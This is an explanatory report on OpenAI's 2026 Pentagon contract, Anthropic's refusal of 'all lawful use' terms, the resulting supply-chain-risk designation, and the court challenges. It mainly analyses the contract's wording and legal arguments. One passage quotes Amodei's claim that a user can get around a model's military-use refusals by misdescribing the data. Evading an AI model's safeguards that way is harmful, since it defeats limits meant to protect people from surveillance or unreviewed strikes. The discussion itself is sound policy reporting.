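# The release of GPT-5.4 in March 2026, OpenAI's Pentagon contract and the move of users to Claude

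## What happened in the weeks around the release?

GPT-5.4 is a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to write, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI released it on Thursday 5 March 2026. Six days earlier, the company had announced a contract to run its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Its rival Anthropic was then the only company with a model in use on those networks, and a few hours before OpenAI's announcement President Donald Trump had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

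### The companies and what they sell

OpenAI, whose chief executive is Sam Altman, makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Anthropic makes Claude, which is the name of both its chatbot and the models behind it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, left OpenAI with other leaders there to found the company in 2021. Anthropic has pitched itself ever since as the more safety-minded of the leading AI companies, according to the Associated Press report *Hegseth warns Anthropic to let the military use company's AI tech* (Klepper, O'Brien and Toropin, 2026).

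Anyone can use either chatbot for free in a phone app or a browser. People who want stronger models or higher limits pay for a monthly plan. Software developers pay for the API, which lets their own programs send requests to a model. These differences matter when discussing people leaving ChatGPT, because deleting the phone app does not cancel a plan, and a firm that builds on the API has no app to delete.

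Models read and write in tokens, units of a few characters each, and OpenAI bills API customers by the token, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 with computer vision, tool use enhancements* (2026). A context window is the number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Native computer use is a model's built-in ability to operate ordinary software through screenshots, mouse and keyboard.

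The US defence ministry has two names. Congress named it the Department of Defense in a 1949 act, and in September 2025 Trump issued an executive order introducing "Department of War", the name his administration uses. Both names are still used because an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's later lawsuit in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, cited both the act and the executive order in her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) and used "Department of War" because the parties did. "The Pentagon", the name of the department's building, can be used with either name.

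### Claude on the classified networks

Lin's order also contains the most complete timeline of the dealings between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The timeline relies partly on declarations by Anthropic's staff, though the government did not challenge several of the important ones.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since November 2024 through Palantir, a data analytics company that builds military software. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work such as analysing top secret documents. Its usage policy was looser than the civilian one but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic in July 2025, worth up to $200 million, with those limits in force. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI got contracts with the same maximum value, but Klepper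 and colleagues reported that in late February 2026 those three still worked only on unclassified systems.

The Pentagon's attitude changed after Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, took over the AI portfolio in August 2025. Michael later said he had found Anthropic's terms of use too restrictive for the military's work, SecurityWeek reported. That autumn the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's internal AI platform, and the Pentagon asked for the right to use every version of Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed except on two points, both already covered by its policy. Michael then spent three months presenting the company with scenarios, including a Chinese hypersonic missile and a drone swarm. By his account, Anthropic offered an exception for each one, but he decided that exceptions were not enough because he could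 not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next twenty years.

The two sides give different accounts of these conversations. Michael told the court that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to cross a red line (a use the company says it will not permit). Anthropic responded, in Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, that every version of its proposed contract language would have allowed missile defence.

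In early January 2026, US forces raided Venezuela and captured its leader, Nicolás Maduro. They used Claude in the operation, through Palantir, and Anthropic later asked Palantir about it. Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael took it as a sign that the company might cut off access. Fortune (2026) quoted his recollection: "what if this software went down, some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened". The military had no other model in classified use.

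On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the Pentagon's bargaining position general policy. In the Department of War's AI strategy memorandum (2026), he told officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by early July, because the department must have models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Most of the memorandum is about speed. Hegseth described military AI as a race, wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release, and judged moving too slowly to be riskier than using models that do not behave quite as their makers intended. He made no exception for any supplier, so OpenAI, Google and xAI faced the same term as Anthropic.

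The talks went badly from then on. In January, after weeks of silence, Michael wrote to Amodei, hoping that Anthropic had changed its view. Amodei repeated the two limits. Michael called them "just not workable" and offered one more chance to agree on principles. The emails came out on 30 June in one of Anthropic's lawsuits, and The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) draws on them.

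### The ultimatum and the refusal

Hegseth met Amodei on Tuesday 24 February and brought the deputy secretary, two under secretaries, his chief spokesman and the Pentagon's top lawyer.

 

Axios's *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) has the most detailed account of the meeting. Hegseth praised Claude, then told Amodei to accept the Pentagon's term by Friday evening or face one of two penalties. The Pentagon could cut ties and declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's products endanger national security. Other military suppliers would then have to certify that they did not use Claude in their work. Alternatively, the government could force Anthropic to supply a model without the safeguards by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept and prioritise national defence contracts.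 Hegseth also brought up the Palantir conversation, and Amodei denied that Anthropic had raised any concern about the raid. Axios's sources added that the Pentagon was already speeding up talks about classified work with Google and with OpenAI, which reached its deal that Friday.

Amodei refused on Thursday 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a separate reason for each exception. On surveillance, he supported lawful foreign intelligence work but argued that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values and that the law has not caught up with AI. Agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless alone, but an agency could use AI to assemble them automatically into a picture of every American's life, and a contract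 for any lawful use would permit this.

Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, because he thought today's models were too unreliable and would put troops and civilians at risk. He accepted that such weapons may one day prove critical to national defence. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted. Amodei also pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was indispensable. He promised to help with the handover if the Pentagon preferred another supplier.

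Michael put the Pentagon's case the same day in CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*. He said that the uses Anthropic feared were already against the law or Pentagon policy, so a supplier had no need to forbid them. The military wanted to treat AI like any other technology it buys and to take responsibility for unlawful use itself. He said it could not leave its rules "in the hands of one private company" and, with China developing military AI, would never promise a company in writing not to defend the country. Toropin and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Anthropic 'cannot in good conscience accede' to Pentagon's demands, CEO says* that Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, likewise denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that work without human involvement. According to Breaking Defense, Michael had told reporters earlier in February that he wanted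 guardrails, but ones tuned for military applications.

Michael said he had made real concessions. The Pentagon would acknowledge in writing both the laws that restrict military surveillance of Americans and its existing policies on autonomous weapons, and it had invited Anthropic to join its AI ethics board. Anthropic replied that the new wording made almost no progress and included legal language that would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards at will.

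Officially, then, neither side wanted the two uses, but they disagreed about whether a promise to obey the law was enough. Amodei's example of purchased data is a good argument that it was not, because the practice is legal but could amount to what many people would call mass surveillance. On weapons, the Pentagon was offering to acknowledge policies that it can rewrite. The Pentagon's worry about depending on one supplier is harder to dismiss. Anthropic told the court that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the model is running inside a classified system, and the government did not dispute this. But a model can still refuse a request because of how its maker trained it, and Michael feared, among other things, a refusal during an operation. That concern applies to any company's safeguards, including OpenAI's.

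At 3:47 pm Washington time on Friday 27 February, before the deadline that most reports put at 5:01 pm, Trump posted an order to all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon and others had six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Altman had taken Anthropic's side in a television interview that day and had suggested that OpenAI shared its red lines (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). That night he announced OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, which allowed "all lawful purposes" but included limits that OpenAI considered sufficient to protect those red lines.

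### The order of events

Reports disagree about several dates in the week that followed, mostly for minor reasons. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026) is timestamped 3:12 am on 28 February in universal time, which was 10:12 pm on 27 February in Washington. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on 28 February and updated on 2 March, also dates the agreement to 27 February. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 sets new records on professional benchmarks* (2026) puts the release of GPT-5.3 Instant, an update to ChatGPT's most-used model, on a Monday in one passage and two days before GPT-5.4 in another. The second is correct, since OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) is dated Tuesday 3 March.

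The designation has more than one date because it went through several steps. Hegseth announced it on 27 February and signed it on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letters on 4 March. Amodei confirmed this publicly on 5 March in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), where he also wrote of productive talks with the Pentagon over the preceding days. The Financial Times had reported those talks on 4 March, according to Hendrix's *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026). Michael then denied that any negotiation was active. Lin's order dates the Pentagon's internal memo on removing Claude to 5 March, but CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* and Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) both give 6 March, and their reporters had seen the document.

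| Date in 2026 (Washington time) | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 24 February | Hegseth gives Amodei until Friday to accept "all lawful purposes" |
| Thursday 26 February | Amodei refuses |
| Friday 27 February, 3:47 pm | Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology |
| Friday 27 February, about 5 pm | Hegseth announces the supply chain risk designation |
| Friday 27 February, night | OpenAI announces its agreement with the Pentagon |
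| Saturday 28 February | Claude rises in Apple's US App Store ranking, which it comes to lead |
| Monday 2 March | OpenAI publishes an amendment to the contract on domestic surveillance |
| Tuesday 3 March | OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant and, the same afternoon, teases GPT-5.4 |
| Tuesday 3 March | Hegseth signs the designation |
| Wednesday 4 March | Anthropic receives formal notice of the designation |
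| Thursday 5 March | Amodei confirms the designation publicly and says Anthropic will challenge it in court |
| Thursday 5 March | OpenAI releases GPT-5.4 |
| Friday 6 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders Anthropic's products off military systems within 180 days |

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 while people were cancelling ChatGPT over the Pentagon contract, and on the same day that Anthropic confirmed its designation. Many reports presented the release as OpenAI's response to the pressure. The timing is consistent with that explanation but doesn't confirm it, because OpenAI may have set the launch date before the dispute came to a head.

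## What did OpenAI agree with the Pentagon, and why did critics object?

OpenAI's deal of 27 February extended an existing contract. In July 2025 the company had agreed to build AI prototypes for the Pentagon, and the new terms took that work onto classified networks, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). OpenAI published two paragraphs of the text on 28 February and two more sentences on 2 March. Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon released the rest, so nearly everything critics and defenders wrote about the contract that spring depends on those few lines.

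### The published clauses

The first clause lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", the term Anthropic had refused. Any use must also fit "operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols", but OpenAI did not name the protocols.

The second clause bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The ban does not apply where no rule requires human control. The main rule is a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each strike, as The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* pointed out. The contract also bars the system from making other high-stakes decisions,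 but only where existing rules require a human to approve them. It repeats the directive's requirement for rigorous testing before the military deploys an autonomous or semi-autonomous system.

On surveillance, the agreement requires the Pentagon to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment (the constitutional limit on searches), two intelligence statutes, Executive Order 12333 and its own directives, which require "a defined foreign intelligence purpose". The executive order lets intelligence agencies collect communications abroad, including those of Americans who turn up in them. The agreement also prohibits "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities", which apparently allows monitoring of U.S. persons (roughly, citizens and permanent residents) with some constraint. According to *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe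 as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026), Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, called such wording "not a complete prohibition" and thought it was there to leave the leadership options. The agreement also rules out domestic law enforcement except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the use of troops as police, and other laws permit it.

So each limit prohibits roughly what some existing law or policy already prohibits. Anthropic had wanted two bans that would apply even to legal uses.

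### OpenAI's case for the deal

OpenAI claimed that its contract had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's". It listed three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as those in a "social credit" system. It argued that these limits would hold, relying more on who runs the software than on the contract's clauses.

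The models would run only in the cloud, never on "edge" devices such as a drone's onboard computer. OpenAI would keep control of what it calls its safety stack, which includes the refusals trained into the models and the classifiers (smaller models that check requests and answers and can block them). OpenAI engineers with security clearances would work alongside the military, and cleared safety researchers would be "in the loop". OpenAI could end the contract if the government broke the terms.

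Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, made the fullest version of this argument on LinkedIn. Glover quotes her as saying the Pentagon's position was "build the model however you want, refuse whatever requests you want", so long as OpenAI did not try to govern military operations through a usage policy. Mulligan thought technical controls were often more reliable than contract clauses. She also said OpenAI had accepted "all lawful uses" but had made the Pentagon write the relevant laws into the contract, as protection against later changes.

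OpenAI also presented the deal as a way to calm the dispute. It had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms and to try to settle with Anthropic. It had also told the government that it should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk.

The comparison with Anthropic is the weakest part of this case. OpenAI presented its safeguards as an alternative to Anthropic's approach, but Anthropic apparently had the same kinds of safeguards as well as its written bans. The blogger thezvi wrote in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, partly from private sources, that Claude Gov already came with trained refusals, monitoring classifiers and Anthropic engineers to help run it. It isn't known whether Anthropic's contract guaranteed these or the Pentagon just allowed them.

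### Does a promise to obey the law add anything?

Critics objected first that a company gains little by forbidding what the law already forbids. Laws can change, and Pentagon policies even more easily. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, saw nothing in the published text to stop the Pentagon from rewriting the policies cited there (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*). OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so its systems must meet today's standards even if the government later relaxes them.

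The published wording only partly supports this. It dates Directive 3000.09 to 25 January 2023, but in the sentence about testing. The sentence about human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date. The contract wording cites the surveillance statutes only by the years Congress passed them, as lawyers normally do with laws that Congress has amended many times since. According to thezvi, almost every legal opinion on the question rejected OpenAI's reading.

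Critics also questioned who would interpret the law. Jake Laperruque, a surveillance specialist at the same centre as Jain, gave examples of mass surveillance that the government considered legal at the time, including the nationwide collection of Americans' phone records for a decade. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, added that the government has never published its legal reasoning for buying personal data without a warrant, and that no independent court has ruled on the practice. Altman's position was unclear. Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance* reported that he wrote he would rather go to jail than follow an order he believed unconstitutional. A day later he told staff that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the technology, according to a CNBC report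 cited in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026).

Mulligan replied that critics who didn't trust the government to follow laws and contracts could not also believe that Anthropic's contract would have restrained it. This answers critics who expect the Pentagon to break its word, but not the more common worry that the Pentagon would follow a contract whose wording allows a great deal. Anthropic wanted an explicit ban because it would leave less to interpret.

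OpenAI relied mainly on cloud-only deployment to keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons. It argued that such a weapon would need a model on board, which the contract does not cover. The Decoder objected that a drone could receive targeting decisions over a data link from a model on a server, with no human involved. In a related comment quoted by Glover, an unnamed source told The Verge that much of the work leading to a strike, such as identifying and tracking targets, already happens in the cloud. Cloud-only deployment does prevent OpenAI's model from flying a drone that has lost its connection, but the model could still choose targets for a connected drone. The weapons clause permits this wherever policy does, so OpenAI would have to prevent it with its safety stack or its staff. The amendment of 2 March did not change this clause.

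### Bought data and the amendment of 2 March

A more specific objection was that no law stops an agency from buying Americans' data in bulk and having AI analyse it. Amodei had raised this problem when he refused the Pentagon's terms, and Jain raised it again about OpenAI's contract. OpenAI changed the contract because of this objection.

OpenAI's first answers were poor. When an X user asked Mulligan whether the contract would let the Pentagon analyse commercially available data at scale, she replied that the Pentagon "has no legal authority to do this". The Intercept showed that she was wrong. A declassified 2022 US intelligence report had described the Pentagon buying such data, and in 2021 Senator Ron Wyden's office had found that the Defense Intelligence Agency was buying Americans' phone locations without warrants. The agency's lawyers had approved the purchases.

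On Monday 2 March, Altman went back to Michael to rework the text. He also posted on X a memo he had sent to staff. "We shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday", he wrote. He said he had been trying to calm the dispute before it got much worse, but the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy". The negotiation had taken about three days, from Wednesday to Friday, according to thezvi.

The amendment's first sentence says that, in keeping with applicable laws, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The second says the Pentagon understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The original wording covered only "private information", which would have left location, web browsing and financial records from data brokers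 open to use, according to Axios' *Scoop* on the amendment.

OpenAI also announced that the contract would exclude the Pentagon's intelligence agencies. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mulligan named three of them: the National Security Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Each would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. Earlier she had given a narrower assurance that the contract did not cover work under Title 50, the part of US law that governs covert intelligence. That assurance would not have excluded the work that the Defense Intelligence Agency does under Title 10, the law on military operations, but excluding the agency by name does. However, the exclusion is not in the two sentences that OpenAI published, and OpenAI wrote only that the Pentagon had "affirmed" it.

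Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept he did not believe the exclusion was in the contract, because it would keep OpenAI's tools out of urgent intelligence work, such as that for the war with Iran. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. Laperruque thought the exclusion was meaningful but wanted to know whether an intelligence agency could ask another part of the Pentagon to run its requests, and whether OpenAI meant to keep the restriction. Mulligan had already said she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place".

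Even sceptics considered the wording on bought data an improvement. Carson noted that a ban on using commercial datasets for intelligence goes beyond current law. It is the only published limit that clearly does so, though how far it goes depends on how the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" are interpreted.

Both words describe the user's purpose. When the government collects Americans' data while looking for foreigners, it calls the collection incidental, and it can expect this collection without intending it. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard passed on the informal opinion of the head of a law firm, who said that intent is harder to prove than recklessness or negligence and was surprised that the amendment covered neither. The word "surveillance" is also a problem because, as Laperruque explained, the government takes it to cover only the collection of data, not searches of data that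 it already holds.

### One set of phone records under both texts

US Special Operations Command once bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. Laperruque calculated that if one user in a hundred was American, the military got location data on nearly a million Americans. Suppose an analyst at the command now loads those records into OpenAI's system.

Under the original text, the analyst faces few obstacles. The government considers the purchase lawful, so the use satisfies the first clause. The records came from a commercial seller, so the Pentagon can argue that they are not "private information" and that the surveillance clause does not apply. If the clause does apply, the analyst needs a foreign intelligence purpose and must avoid "unconstrained" monitoring. Almost any stated limit on the search would count as a constraint.

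How much the amended text restricts the analyst depends on the request. It prohibits asking the system to follow a named American's phone for a month, because that is deliberate tracking with bought data. But if the analyst asks which phones were near a foreign suspect's hotel in Istanbul, some will belong to Americans, and the Pentagon can call the collection of their data incidental.

A third request, for a list of the phones that were on a certain street in Tulsa on 2 March, is harder to classify. Most people would call that surveillance of Americans. Carson, playing what he called an "evil" Pentagon general counsel, used a similar example to show how a lawyer might defend such a search. The lawyer could argue that it is not "surveillance" as intelligence law uses the word, because it intercepts no communications, and that it is not "tracking" or "monitoring", because it follows no particular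 person over time. Carson was unsure whether the Pentagon would read the contract this way, and thought the new language would be a real restriction if applied in good faith. The exclusion of the intelligence agencies would not affect any of these requests, because Special Operations Command is not one of the agencies Mulligan named.

### The secrecy of the contract

Definitions elsewhere in the contract could settle some of these questions, but the public could not see them. Mulligan had promised a fuller explanation of the terms, but on 3 March she told a critic on X, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you." Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, told The Intercept that only releasing the contract could settle the matter. He saw two bad possibilities: OpenAI knew that its red lines were hollow, or it understood the contract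 differently from the Pentagon.

Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, was more forgiving. In remarks that thezvi collected, he said he was not surprised that a defence contractor could not publish an important contract, and noted that Anthropic had not published its own either. The public therefore had to decide whether to trust OpenAI. According to Nolan, outside analysts and some OpenAI employees asked for independent lawyers to read the full contract and report to worried staff.

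### Altman, Amodei and the leaked memo

On the day of the deal, Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported a memo in which Altman had told staff that OpenAI would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. If thezvi's dates are right, OpenAI was already negotiating with the Pentagon. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton School's Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that the other companies could have stood with Anthropic but "let the administration play them off against one another". The Decoder similarly argued that a joint refusal by the leading companies would have left the Pentagon with much less bargaining power.

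Altman replied that he had wanted to de-escalate and to get terms that every company could use. He did not know exactly what the Pentagon had offered Anthropic, but he thought Anthropic should have accepted if it was the same deal. According to thezvi, OpenAI had not compared terms with Anthropic because it believed that antitrust law forbade this. OpenAI continued to oppose the designation, and on 4 March Connie LaRossa, who leads its US national security policy, said publicly that the company was working to have it removed. But Anthropic's strongest bargaining advantage had been that the Pentagon had no other model on its classified networks, and OpenAI had agreed to supply one.

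Amodei was much more critical of Altman's motives. Within hours of the deal, he sent a memo of about 1,600 words to more than 2,000 employees, which The Information published on 4 March. In it, he accused Altman of undercutting public support for Anthropic so that the government could punish it more easily. He called Altman's public statements "straight up lies" and OpenAI's staff "sort of a gullible bunch". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* covers the memo at length.

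Amodei also wrote in the memo that safeguards like OpenAI's were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use, because the red lines depend on facts that a model cannot determine, such as whether a human will review its output before a strike, whether the people in a dataset are Americans, or how somebody obtained the data. A user can often get around a refusal by misdescribing the data. This directly challenges Mulligan's claim that technical controls are more reliable than contracts. OpenAI's cleared engineers might know some of these facts, though it is unclear how much they would see.

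Amodei gave political reasons for the Pentagon's hostility, including that Anthropic had not donated to Trump or offered him "dictator-style praise". He also claimed that late in the talks the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted one phrase, about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". Anthropic refused because the phrase described what it feared most. Three days later the Pentagon agreed with OpenAI on language about commercially acquired data. Bullock was puzzled that the Pentagon would accept terms so close to those it had punished Anthropic for requesting. A Pentagon official told Axios that "personal vendettas" had made Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, unwilling to have a reasonable discussion. Another possible explanation is that the Pentagon reads "deliberate" as narrowly as Carson's imaginary lawyer, but the public evidence doesn't show which explanation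 is right.

The memo annoyed some people who had sympathised with Anthropic, partly because many OpenAI employees had signed open letters supporting Anthropic's red lines (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*). On 5 March Amodei apologised for the tone. He said that he had written the memo on a difficult day, that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views" and that it was by then out of date. He did not say which of its claims he still believed. The same day Altman said, apparently in reply, that it is "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power.

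### Protest inside OpenAI

Ninety-eight OpenAI employees and 796 from Google signed an open letter urging their companies not to let their models be used for domestic surveillance or for killing without human oversight, according to ChatAI's *OpenAI Amends Pentagon AI Deal After Altman Calls Rollout ‘Opportunistic and Sloppy’*. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist at OpenAI, wrote in a post viewed nearly 500,000 times that he did not think "this deal was worth it". Others defended the company. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works part-time at OpenAI, wrote that its staff meant what they said about the red lines and were not looking for loopholes, though he agreed that much would depend on how the deal worked in practice.

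Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of the hardware and robotics staff, resigned on 7 March. She accepted that AI has a role in national security, but wrote that spying on Americans without court oversight and letting machines kill without human approval were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". The Nightly's *OpenAI hardware chief Caitlin Kalinowski resigns over Pentagon AI deal* reported that in a later post she called it a governance concern, because OpenAI had announced the deal "without the guardrails defined". Her complaint about haste is close to what Altman had already admitted. Several headlines called her the head of hardware or robotics, but The Decoder (2026) corrected its report to say that other people ran both divisions.

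### The contract in late 2026

It is unclear whether the Pentagon signed the amendment. When Axios reported the new wording, its sources said the two sides had agreed on it but had not formally signed. On 4 March LaRossa said the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated", with three months set aside to work out the technical controls and specific uses. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 the next day, while parts of the deal were still open.

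More of the contract became public in September, after The Intercept sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act. An amended contract dated 27 February allows OpenAI engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including the military's combatant commands. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section, which may contain the safeguards OpenAI described.

In another document from the release, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). OpenAI said that this was an early draft and that the Pentagon removed the phrase after OpenAI rejected it. However, The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and the document was not marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, but hours later told The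 Intercept to disregard the confirmation while the Pentagon looked into it. Even if OpenAI is right, the Pentagon did at some point ask for a model that refused less. That is hard to reconcile with Mulligan's account that the Pentagon left refusals entirely to OpenAI, unless she meant only the final talks.

The Pentagon has meanwhile widened its use of OpenAI's products. On 31 August it approved one for unclassified work after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). That approval is separate from the classified deployment.

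Nate Evans, an OpenAI spokesman, told The Intercept in September that the three red lines are "reflected in our signed agreement", but he did not mention bought data or the intelligence agencies. The only contract in the release that covers OpenAI's classified work predates the amendment by three days, so it cannot show whether the Pentagon signed the new wording.

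## What did the supply chain risk designation do, and was it lawful?

The designation let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and the work that contractors do for it. It did not stop those contractors from using Claude elsewhere, although Hegseth had announced on 27 February that it would. He relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of them in two courts. Anthropic won in San Francisco and lost in Washington, and its request for the full Washington court to rehear the case was still pending on 20 November 2026.

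### The two statutes

Congress passed the older law in 2010 because it feared that a global technology industry had left military networks open to attack. The law, now section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, military command or weapons. The secretary must find a risk that "an adversary" may sabotage such a system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it "or otherwise subvert" it. In 2012 the Pentagon said the threat came from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Judge Lin reviewed this history in August in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

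An American contractor normally gets a chance to defend itself before the government bars it. Section 3252 omits this step. Lin thought this was presumably because most hostile suppliers are foreign and have no right to it. The secretary must instead consult procurement officials and determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also tell Congress which other measures he considered. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

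The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 defines the risk more broadly. The risk can come from "any person", and the harmful acts include "manipulating" a product to "deny" its function. Officials must normally give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, but can act first in urgent cases. According to Hickey's *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026), a supplier has 60 days to challenge an exclusion, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear the case. The statute is rarely used, according to Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog.

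The Pentagon had not publicly used such a label on an American company before, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Earlier cases could have gone unannounced, since section 3252 lets the Pentagon limit what it discloses. *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) notes that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. Nobody accused Anthropic of such ties. The Pentagon applied the label because the company had openly refused a contract term.

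### From the announcement to the removal order

Hegseth announced the designation on 27 February, before his department had written down its reasons. The only risk analysis behind the section 3252 designation is a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March. The next day, Hegseth signed the formal determination and sent six identical letters to congressional committees. Anthropic received notice on 4 March but did not get the determination until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

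In the memo, Michael repeated his complaints from the negotiations: Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, had by his account asked for an "approval role" in military operations, and had questioned the use of Claude in one operation. He added that the company had used the talks for publicity and become "increasingly hostile" in the press. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war.

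Two days after he wrote this, Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and told him, "I think we are very close here." The email, which came out in the lawsuit, is hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic might sabotage the military.

Amodei publicly confirmed the designation on 5 March, and the Pentagon's chief information officer then gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The D.C. Circuit, like reporters, dated this order to 6 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the court's opinion at length. The order covered every Pentagon system and network, and the chief information officer extended the ban to all contracts with defence companies.

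### How far the ban reached

In his post of 27 February, Hegseth wrote that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this meant a firm selling boots to the Army could not use Claude for its payroll. In his statement of 5 March, Amodei said the designation was much narrower and applied to customers only when they used Claude directly in their contracts with the Pentagon.

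Amodei was right about the law. The government told Lin that the section 3252 designation excluded Anthropic only from procurements involving national security systems, and it conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's wider ban. The designation under the 2018 Act also applies to work for the Pentagon. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, said the label blocked contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts.

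Still, companies had reason to take Hegseth's words seriously. He had not withdrawn them by late August. The government's lawyers asked Lin to assume Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote, but at a hearing in March they had refused to agree to an order blocking it. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce the ban quietly by denying new contracts to companies that ignored it. Several law firms had already advised clients that the safest course might be to re-evaluate their dealings with Anthropic.

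Section 3252 gives the defence secretary no power over other agencies' suppliers. Trump's order was a separate measure covering the rest of the government, and many agencies obeyed it immediately. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for other agencies, suspended Claude on its AI platform, and State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".

### The early rulings

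Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. In San Francisco it challenged the section 3252 designation, Hegseth's post and Trump's order. In Washington it challenged the designation under the 2018 Act.

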